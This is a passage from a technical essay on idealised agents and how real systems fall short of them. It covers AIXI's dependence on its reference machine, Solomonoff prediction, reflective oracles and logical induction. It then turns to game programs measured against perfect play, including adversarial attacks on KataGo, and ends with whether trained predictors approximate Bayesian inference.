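Leike and Hutter's theorem applies to any computable policy, not just standing still. For any such policy and any threshold $\varepsilon$ above zero, there is a reference machine with which AIXI will follow the policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than $\varepsilon$. They call the resulting prior dogmatic. In their proof, the hypothesis that disobedience is punished keeps a weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ while the agent obeys, so disobeying is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. The policy can be very bad. For example, if an agent earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI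 follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, although tossing a coin would get half of them right.

If AIXI has a finite lifetime, another choice of machine makes all its actions equally good. This machine reads the first bits of each program as a list of steps at which to swap the agent's two actions. Every possible list has the same weight, so on average the two actions have the same effects.

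These results also affect AIXI's use as a standard. Legg and Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by the reward it earns on average across all computable environments, weighted by the prior. AIXI gets the top score if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI. With a different machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, since for each one there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes anything else.

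It is hard to say what makes a reference machine sensible, so the natural reply, to choose a sensible one, is difficult to carry out. A bad machine can be quite similar to an ordinary one. With a threshold of 0.1, programs written for an ordinary machine need at most 4 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. If we required short translations to and from some approved machine, we would still have to choose the approved machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural choice by studying how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the stable distribution over machines that he was looking for does not exist.

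Another repair is to change the agent. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds extra exploration, and in every computable environment its average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero, regardless of the reference machine. This requires exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. An agent that has fallen into a trap also meets this criterion, because it can do no better from there. So there is an ideal that doesn't depend on the reference machine, but few people would want to build an agent that resembled it.

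Dogmatic priors are contrived, and the theorem doesn't show that AIXI behaves badly with a typical machine. The problem also disappears if the agent considers only worlds in which no mistake is permanent and looks further and further ahead as time passes, because its results then approach the best possible. Outside such settings, the question of what an agent with unlimited computing power would do has no definite answer until someone specifies the prior. Anyone who uses AIXI to predict the behaviour of a trained network therefore needs to say which prior they assume and why the network's architecture and training would give it similar biases.

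### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff's predictor seems to fare much better than AIXI on this point, but Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that its computable approximations lose this advantage.

Suppose a sequence begins with ten zeros. In most programming languages, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones, so a prior based on such a language predicts another zero. But somebody could design a universal machine with a built-in instruction for printing ten zeros followed by ones, and a prior based on that machine might predict a one.

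Defenders of Solomonoff's prior reply that such differences fade as data accumulate. If two people start with Solomonoff priors for different machines and see the same data, their greatest disagreement about any event almost surely shrinks to zero. The theorem behind this reply requires that neither person give probability zero to anything the other considers possible. Solomonoff priors satisfy this condition because each gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it.

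Critics complain that nobody can compute these priors. Defenders reply that people can compute approximations, for example by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that the two replies don't work together.

The reason is an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable prior, meaning a computable way of assigning probabilities to sequences of bits, we can build a sequence by checking at each step which bit is more likely under the prior and writing down the other one. If both are equally likely, we write a zero. The prior never gives the next bit a probability above one half, so its probability for the whole sequence at least halves with every bit and tends to zero. The sequence is computable because these steps are a program for generating it. Every computable prior therefore rules out some computable pattern, and different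 priors can rule out different ones.

Two predictors can see the same evidence, make no mistakes in their calculations, and still move towards complete disagreement. In a crude example, the first predictor treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin, and Putnam's recipe, applied to it, produces a sequence of zeros. The second starts with a 50% credence that all the bits will be zeros and a 50% credence that they are coin tosses. After ten zeros, the second is 99.9% sure that only zeros will follow, while the first still assigns that a probability of zero. As more zeros appear, the second becomes more certain and the first stays at zero.

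We could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same patterns, but that would build in the kind of assumption about the world that Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid.

One objection is that a person could hold the true Solomonoff prior and use approximations only to report it, much as one might write 3.14 for π. Neth accepts that this would avoid the dilemma but doubts that it is possible. Plausibly, any physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior.

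Neth shows that good approximations aren't guaranteed to agree, which is weaker than showing that they usually disagree. If we hold the data fixed and keep adding computing time, approximations to the prior for one machine do approach it. Agreement can fail when the program is fixed and the data keep growing, as happens with any deployed predictor. As with Norton's capsules and ellipsoids, the result depends on how the finite systems approach the limit. Two trained predictors may agree because they share data and architecture, rather than because both are close to Solomonoff's ideal.

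### When the world contains the agent

Even if everyone agreed on a prior, AIXI would still not be part of the world it models. Bayesian theorists usually assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, which Demski and Garrabrant call realizability. Some guarantees about prediction hold without this assumption. If a Bayesian gives a hypothesis a prior weight of $w$, the Bayesian's total loss will never exceed that hypothesis's loss by more than $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. For a weight of 1/1,024, the difference is at most 10 bits, however long the data run. AIXI therefore predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, even if the world isn't computable. But without realizability, its beliefs about which hypothesis is true may oscillate forever, and the existing proofs that it acts well no longer apply.

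An agent inside the world can't satisfy this assumption in the usual way, because it is too small to hold a full model of its world. Demski and Garrabrant describe a second obstacle, which no amount of computing power can remove. In their example, someone is drawing a map of a road that is still under construction, and the builders will see the map and build the road differently to prove it wrong.

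Other agents create the same difficulty. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and a copy of each other's code. If the first is going to play heads, the second can predict this and will play tails. But then the first can predict that and will also play tails. No pair of choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly and playing to win. If each ran the other's code to predict its choice, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever move.

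Giving both players a halting oracle doesn't help either. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that can tell whether any ordinary program eventually stops. With one, the players could predict ordinary programs, but each would now face a program that uses a halting oracle. An agent of this kind always has to be more powerful than whatever it predicts, so two of them can't predict each other.

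Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players who play a game repeatedly will learn to play something close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by being the only one to switch strategy. The theorem requires each player's prior to contain a grain of truth, meaning that it assigns positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses of players who believe that everyone's strategy comes from that set.

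Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small set of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also in the set. But if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best response may not be in the set. AIXI has the same problem on a larger scale, because its own policy is not in its set of computable hypotheses.

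More computation can even make an embedded agent's choice worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own code and can take either a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill. It looks for a proof of "if I take the \$5, I get $x$, and if I take the \$10, I get $y$", for some $x$ and $y$. If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the \$5. If the search ends without finding one, it takes the \$10.

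Now consider the statement that taking the 5 yields \$5 and taking the 10 yields nothing. If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the \$5. It would then be false that it takes the 10, and in formal logic a false condition implies anything, including that the agent gets nothing. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a formal system that can prove this much about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches long enough will find it and take the \$5, while one that gives up early will take the \$10. (Deeper search makes some game programs play worse too, for other reasons.)

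A better-designed agent might avoid this trap, but the example shows that unlimited computing power can't make up for a faulty account of what would happen if the agent acted differently. AIXI doesn't need such an account, because it is outside the world and can treat its action as an input.

Demski and Garrabrant object that the feature that makes a model like AIXI impossible to run sometimes also makes it too unlike its subject. They don't mind the impossibility itself. They think we can learn from AIXI about the part of a real agent's reasoning that resembles Bayesian updating on a good enough set of hypotheses, but an embedded agent also has to solve problems of a different kind. How much this matters presumably depends on the task. We can ignore a network's place in the world when it answers a chemistry question, much as we can ignore air resistance in a short fall, but not when it negotiates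 with copies of itself.

### Reflective oracles

The main repair is the reflective oracle, which the reflective version of AIXI uses. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program $M$ outputs 1 greater than $p$?", where $M$ may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must return yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

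This last rule prevents paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle can answer yes half of the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the rule allows the oracle to answer randomly. In Matching Pennies, each player can query the oracle on which choice has the higher expected payoff. The only consistent result is that both play heads half of the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose this way play a Nash equilibrium in any game with finitely many players and choices.

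They also prove the converse, that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and one oracle would send them both left while another would send them both right. The repaired ideal therefore still depends on a choice of oracle that the theory doesn't determine, as AIXI's behaviour depends on its reference machine.

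In 2016, Leike and colleagues used these oracles to construct a set of policies that includes every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. They proved that some reflective oracles, though not computable, are limit computable. But even with a grain of truth, a Bayesian agent in an unfamiliar world where a mistake can do permanent damage may avoid the actions that would correct its beliefs. Leike and colleagues therefore used Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If all the agents do this, the chance that each is playing a nearly best response tends to one, even if none of them knew the game at the start.

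Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, report that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. They show that ordinary Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game, but not each other's strategies, eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, without added exploration. The players can even come to play randomly, as in Matching Pennies, although Bayesian players are not required to randomise.

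Wyeth and colleagues' proof assumes that all the players share one oracle, though they find it hard to see what could justify this. They speculate that it might make sense for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. The assumption matters in the driving example because two drivers with different oracles might choose opposite sides of the road.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a team mostly at Google, describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Their hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agents themselves. A universe full of similar agents has a shorter description than one full of unrelated agents, so the Solomonoff prior assigns it a higher probability. These agents therefore tend to treat their own choices as evidence about what others will do.

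How an agent evaluates its actions can change what it does in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents compare the consequences of each action with the other player's move held fixed. Defecting always earns one point more, so they defect. An agent that treats its choice as evidence considers the probability $q$ that the other player makes the same choice. The expected value is $2q$ for cooperating and $q + 3(1-q) = 3 - 2q$ for defecting. Cooperating is better whenever $q$ is above 0.75, so an agent that knows it is playing its exact copy will cooperate.

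The paper offers its agent as a potential gold standard for embedded agents that learn together. But there are now two ideal agents, both with unlimited computing power and reflective oracles, and they reason differently, so each does the opposite of the other when it faces a copy of itself. Philosophers have argued for decades about which kind of reasoning is rational, and more computing power doesn't settle the question. To predict how copies of a language model would treat one another, we would need to find out which kind of reasoning, if either, its training had produced.

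### Logical induction

Agents with reflective oracles are still logically omniscient. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues ask how a finite reasoner should assign probabilities to claims it hasn't yet worked out, such as the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Demski and Garrabrant explain that starting with a computable prior over mathematical claims and updating it on each new theorem fails, because no computable prior contains a hypothesis that fits all the theorems. The beliefs therefore swing wildly as the proofs come in.

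Logical induction replaces this with a market. A share in a mathematical claim pays \$1 if the claim is true, and the reasoner's probability for the claim is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Each day a theorem prover adds to the list of proved statements, and the reasoner announces new prices. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible gains grow without limit while possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy can be computed efficiently (in polynomial time) exploits it. Under the usual betting arguments for probability theory, an agent must be protected against every possible bookmaker, which is possible only if it is logically omniscient.

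Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. Their algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders, gives each a range of budgets that cap its losses, and combines them into one big trader. Traders further down the list get smaller shares. On day $n$ the algorithm searches for prices at which the big trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, however the claims turn out. Such prices always exist, because the rules require each trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change, without sudden jumps. The big trader's total gain can therefore never exceed

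$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 1$$

dollar. If any trader on the list could make unlimited profits, the big trader would receive a fixed share of them and its gains would be unlimited too. So none of them can.

Many good properties follow from this condition. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, sketch the proof that the probabilities converge. If the price of a claim swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could make unlimited profit by repeatedly buying at 40 and selling at 60, so the price must settle. Similar arguments show that the limiting probabilities obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every provable claim and 0 for every refutable one. The reasoner also learns patterns before it can check them. If there is no efficient way to predict the distant digits of π, it comes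 to give each of them a probability of about 10% of being a 7. In the limit, it gives every string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives it.

Logical induction has much of what AIXI lacks. It provides a program that anyone could in principle run, the program's beliefs converge, and the theorem about exploitation applies to the program itself. Logical inductors that work from the same axioms must end up agreeing on every claim the axioms settle, so there is a single ideal for those beliefs. For a claim the axioms leave open, the final probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, but the criterion doesn't determine its value, so a range of ideals is acceptable.

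The guarantee barely constrains how quickly a reasoner's prices must improve. It forbids only unlimited profits, so a reasoner could announce absurd prices for the first million days and still qualify, provided that its later prices were good enough. The frictionless formula for a skier comes with a margin of error after three seconds, but we have no comparable estimate of how far a logical inductor's beliefs are from their limit on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their bounds on convergence are poor and that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, and they call it ultimately impractical. The algorithm also doesn't choose which questions are worth thinking about, as a reasoner with limited time must, and it has no procedure for deciding how to act.

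## Game programs measured against perfect play

Mathematicians can define perfect play in games exactly and, for some games, compute it. People can then measure how far a real program falls short, an estimate that logical induction lacks, and check whether each step towards perfect play improves the program's play.

### Perfect play and exploitability

A minimax player chooses the move whose worst possible result is best. Shannon's exhaustive search would find such moves in chess, but it would take far too long from the starting position. Researchers can instead start from final positions and work backwards, storing the result of perfect play for every position they reach. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this retrograde analysis and lists nine men's morris, awari and checkers among solved games. Go is much harder to solve. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) reports that by 2009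 researchers had solved most rectangular boards of up to 30 points, but a full board has 361.

In poker, where players can't see each other's cards, a good player has to vary their bets at random, because predictable bets would give the cards away. Suppose one player's gain is always the other's loss. Write $u(\sigma, \tau)$ for a player's average winnings when they follow strategy $\sigma$ and the opponent follows $\tau$. The minimax theorem states that

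$$\max_{\sigma}\min_{\tau} u(\sigma,\tau) = \min_{\tau}\max_{\sigma} u(\sigma,\tau) = v$$

The number $v$ is the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy wins at least $v$ on average against any opponent, and no strategy can guarantee more. The exploitability of a strategy is how far it falls short of this guarantee when it meets the opponent best suited to beat it:

$$\varepsilon(\sigma) = v - \min_{\tau} u(\sigma,\tau)$$

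In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each option a third of the time, and the game's value is zero. Someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each will break even against an equilibrium player. But an opponent who always plays paper will win half the games and lose a quarter, so the rock-heavy strategy's exploitability is 0.25 points a game. Results against one opponent, even a perfect one, may not reveal the weakness.

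### When deeper search makes play worse

In 1979 the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in some games, searching further ahead makes a program play worse. This is surprising because each extra move of search brings a program, such as one that plays chess, closer to Shannon's exhaustive search.

Suppose a player has two possible moves and both lose. A program looks one move ahead and estimates the two resulting positions, with a 10% chance of mistaking each for a win. Because it takes the better of the two estimates, it judges the original position correctly only if both are right. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the program is wrong 19% of the time. If it had estimated the original position directly, it would have been wrong only 10% of the time.

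In other positions, looking ahead makes the program's evaluation more accurate. If both moves win, it errs only when it misjudges both, which happens 1% of the time. If one wins and one loses, it wrongly rates the position as lost 9% of the time. The overall effect depends on how common each case is. In a game with two moves in every position, where the results of different moves are unrelated and the player to move is winning in about 62% of positions at every depth, looking one move ahead raises the average error from 10% to 11.7%. Looking two moves ahead raises it to 14.1%, and three to 16.0%.

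If errors in chess were independent, a program in a lost position with 30 legal moves would find at least one that looked like a win 96% of the time. Yet faster hardware, which allowed deeper search, was a key reason for Deep Blue's success. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarises a 2010 explanation by Nau and others, which is that deeper search does most harm when there are many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and the estimate can take only a few different values. Chess has many moves, but positions one move apart share nearly all their pieces and usually have similar values, so the errors tend to occur together. If the two losing moves in the example always misled the program together, it would be wrong 10% of the time rather than 19%. Nau and colleagues still found the effect in certain parts of chess and in some variants of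 the board game Kalah.

Another possible reason is that chess games can end at many different depths. Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran the same program with two ways of estimating positions. Deeper search made play worse when the program could recognise a win only at the bottom of the tree of moves, but not when it could recognise wins at various levels.

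### When a finer model of poker gives a worse strategy

Full poker was too large to solve, so researchers grouped similar hands together, found an equilibrium of this smaller game and used it to play the real one. As computers and methods improved, they made the groups finer, expecting the strategies to get closer to equilibrium in the real game. The team that solved the largest simplified game generally won the annual computer competition.

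*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) tested this expectation on Leduc hold'em, a form of poker played with two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one private card, and a shared card appears after the first round of betting. The game is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The table below shows exploitability in thousandths of a small bet per hand. In the first three rows, a player with a restricted view learns only whether the shared card matches their own.

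| What the player can tell apart | Opponent has the same restricted view | Opponent sees the full game |
|---|---|---|
| No private cards | 755.8 | 219.3 |
| Kings from other cards | 272.2 | 69.0 |
| Kings, queens and jacks | 359.9 | 55.2 |
| Everything in the full game | 0 | 0 |

When both players have the same restricted view, letting them tell queens from jacks makes the resulting strategy about a third more exploitable. Even the best equilibrium of this more detailed game has an exploitability of 357.7, so the result isn't explained by the solver happening to find a poor equilibrium among several. Adding bet sizes can also increase exploitability. In a version where players could at first only bet all their chips, adding a pot-sized bet raised it from 238.0 to 373.3.

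Waugh and colleagues explain the mechanism with a small game. Option B earns a player 5 if the opponent plays *c* and 6 if the opponent plays *d*, while option A earns 8 against *c* and nothing against *d*. If the simplified game contains only B and *c*, the solver has to choose B, which earns at least 5 in the full game. If we add A, the solver switches to it because it earns 8 against *c*. But an opponent in the full game can play *d*, which leaves the player with nothing. The extra option lets the solver exploit a limitation that only the opponent in the simplified game has.

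The last column of the table shows the remedy. If the solver gives the opponent every option in the full game, it looks for the strategy with the best worst-case result in that game. Waugh and colleagues prove that giving the player more choices can then never make the result worse. However, this method usually requires too much computation for large games. Waugh and colleagues expected the problem of more choices leading to worse results to be common in larger forms of poker. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) describes the problem as rare, but acknowledges that it can still affect methods that simplify both players' view of the game.

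Perfect play exists in all these games, and a program with complete search and full detail would reach it. Simon's continuity principle may hold for programs very close to that ideal. It is of little use for programs far from it, because the next improvement in search or detail may make their play worse.

### Leela Chess Zero in the endgame

Chess tablebases give the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used them to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned mainly by playing against itself. Leela's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores the most promising lines, one simulation at a time. The paper compared a version from very early in training with the strongest available in May 2021. It counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into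 a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

The strong version made no mistakes in three-piece endings when it used 400 simulations per move. The error rates below cover six kinds of four-piece ending, with 20.6 million positions in all.

| Version of the network | Network's first choice | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| After 60 training updates | 10% | 0.83% |
| Strongest version | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

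The strong version with search made 714 mistakes, about one in every 29,000 positions. In these endings, training and search both brought play very close to perfect.

More search occasionally led the program to choose a worse move. In one position, the network's first choice was a winning pawn move, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations replaced it with a king move that only drew. The program settled on the pawn move again after about 2,700 simulations. In every case Haque and colleagues examined, a deep enough search corrected the mistake.

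The remaining errors depended partly on how common a type of position was. In endings with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of the positions were draws. The strong network's first choice was wrong in 2% of these draws but in only 0.15% of the wins. Rare positions are no harder than common ones for an unbounded player, but a trained network was probably trained on fewer examples of them. Haque and colleagues left checking this in Leela's training games to later work.

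Their definition of a mistake also favours the program. Like Shannon's perfect players, it treats all wins alike, so a move that keeps the win but makes no progress isn't a mistake. A program that played only such moves would score perfectly but draw its games under the fifty-move rule.

### Poker programs against a tailored opponent

Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with more than $10^{160}$ decision points. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) presents a way to calculate a minimum value for it. The method uses an opponent that knows the strategy of the poker program being tested. After each of the program's actions, the opponent uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each of the 1,326 possible private hands. It then picks the action with the best expected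 result, assuming that nobody will bet again. Because this opponent plays legal poker, the best possible opponent must win at least as much.

The test covered four leading programs from the annual competition, including those that came second and third in 2016. Folding every hand loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. The tailored opponent won more than 3,180 thousandths per hand from every program, and about 5,000 from the worst. Each program would therefore have lost less than a quarter as much against its worst opponent by folding every hand.

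In matches against one another, the best three programs of 2016 were within 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Their ranking was also misleading, because Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but was more exploitable in these tests.

Most of the loss came from treating different hands as the same. Lisý and Bowling therefore tested a program that distinguished every hand but considered only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. Against an opponent limited to the same four actions, the program could lose at most 90 thousandths per hand. When the tailored opponent could use 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403 thousandths per hand from the program. The program was close to perfect play in the simplified game but far from it in real poker.

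This result also shows that a failed attack can be weak evidence that a program is hard to beat. When limited to the four actions, the tailored opponent lost 536 per hand to the same program, although a perfect opponent would have won 90 per hand. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) later judged that methods based on simplified games had become mostly obsolete, citing the huge losses that Lisý and Bowling had found.

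### KataGo and the cyclic attack

KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network on any position, but had no access to the network's parameters. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

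The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play much better than the best humans. A perfect player that took black and white equally often would win at least half its games against any opponent.

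More search helped KataGo, but only gradually. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on very good home computers.

The adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack from the adversary's games and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

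KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary could hardly win a game, but after more training the adversary began winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses. One defense alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

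| Program attacked | Attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of repair | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
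| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

These attackers all used some form of the ring attack. The variations look minor to a person, who could stop each about equally easily, but training KataGo against one version did not reliably protect it against the next. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move.

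The repairs did make attacks harder. One attacker trained from an early starting point won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation compared with finding a new one. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

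### Strong play without safe play

A program trained towards perfect play will usually beat ordinary opponents. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in which he received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that he lost the first and won the next two. Before the match he said that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He won the deciding game by concentrating on territory and avoiding fights, so that game tested KataGo's ordinary strength rather than its weakness against rings of stones.

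Shin thought KataGo was "too perfect" because it took no desperate risks when it was behind. A minimax player would have the same fault. In a lost position, every move loses to the best reply, so the player has no basis for choosing the one a human would find hardest to answer. But KataGo's play wasn't always orthodox. Shin thought its second move in the first game may have lost it a point, though the move also made his month of preparation useless.

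Very strong programs are often vulnerable to some opponents, whereas a perfect player is safe against all of them because its calculation covers every possible reply. KataGo trained against copies of itself, which rarely, if ever, played for a ring. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the adversary, which beats KataGo. This cycle exists even though idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, and some researchers had argued that in games like Go, stronger players beat weaker ones more consistently as skill increases. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the weakness, because the vision transformer had it too.

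Both teams suggested training against a varied population of opponents instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports testing this idea in a two-player fighting game. Agents trained this way were harder to exploit than an agent trained in a single-player setting. But a newly trained exploiter still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time, and people could beat them fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

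Programs have come close to safe play in games small enough for the available computing power. In 2015 researchers essentially solved heads-up *limit* hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. The game has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and solving it took more than 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, and in a game of that size no number of failed attacks can show that a program is safe. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 as a playing partner and to analyse their games, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness before they did.

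## Whether trained predictors reason like ideal Bayesians

KataGo trained by playing to beat copies of itself, and nothing in that training measured how far it was from perfect play. The ideal fits pretraining on text better, because the training loss has a lowest possible value and the predictor that reaches it is an ideal Bayesian. However, that predictor's prior is the mix of tasks in the training data, which need not resemble the Solomonoff prior.

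### The predictor with the lowest loss

Suppose a box holds two coins, a fair one and one that lands heads 80% of the time. Each training sequence comes from one of them, picked at random, with no label showing which. Out of 200 sequences, about 130 begin with heads, 50 from the fair coin and 80 from the biased one. About 89 of those 130 continue with a second head, so heads follows heads 68.5% of the time. A network that predicts heads with probability 68.5% after a first head has an average loss of 0.90 bits. If it instead predicted 80%, as if the coin were certainly the biased one, its average loss would be 0.95 bits.

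Bayes' rule gives the same answer. After one head, the probability that the coin is the biased one is 80/130, or 61.5%, and the chance of another head is 0.615 × 0.8 + 0.385 × 0.5 = 0.685. Training pushes the network's predictions towards the frequencies in the data, which already agree with Bayes' rule, so nobody has to build the rule into the network.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, state the argument in general form. Let $w_\nu$ be the share of training sequences that come from task $\nu$, and let $\nu(x)$ be the probability that this task produces the sequence $x$. The Bayesian with the training mix as its prior gives $x$ the probability $\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$. The average loss of any predictor $\rho$ is then

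$$L(\rho) = H(\xi) + D(\xi \,\|\, \rho)$$

The first term is the randomness of the data, which is the same for every predictor. The second measures how far $\rho$'s probabilities are from the Bayesian's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two predictors agree.

A network that reached this minimum would work out which task it faced from the input sequence while its parameters stayed fixed, which is an example of in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to any way a model uses its context to adapt its predictions and reduce its loss. If the box held coins of every bias in equal proportions, the ideal in-context learner would predict heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ flips. After 7 heads in 10 flips, that is 8/12, or two thirds.

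Real networks don't reach the minimum loss exactly. Li and Teng prove that the extra prediction error, averaged over the training mix, is at most proportional to the extra loss, so a small excess does little harm on average, though it can do great harm in a rare task. Suppose that one training sequence in a million starts with a particular series of bits. A predictor could guess at random for the next 10,000 bits of those sequences, and its average loss per sequence would rise by at most 0.01 bits. Training would hardly penalise this, but the network's predictions after that opening would be nothing like Bayesian prediction. Simon's continuity principle therefore holds for average performance across the training mix but can fail for tasks that are rare in it. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, which seldom came up in self-play, follows a similar pattern.

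### Networks trained on problems with known answers

Researchers can test the argument on problems for which they can calculate the Bayesian answer. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested it on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep an internal state. Ten of the tasks asked for predictions, such as the next flip of a coin with an unknown bias. In the other four, the network chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. Every episode lasted 20 steps and had new hidden values. After training, the predictions were almost indistinguishable from the ideal ones, and networks that started from different random parameters behaved in nearly the same way. On the slot machines, the networks earned about as much as an ideal agent. The paper compared rewards because several policies can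 be optimal, so this result doesn't show that the networks made the same choices as the ideal agent.

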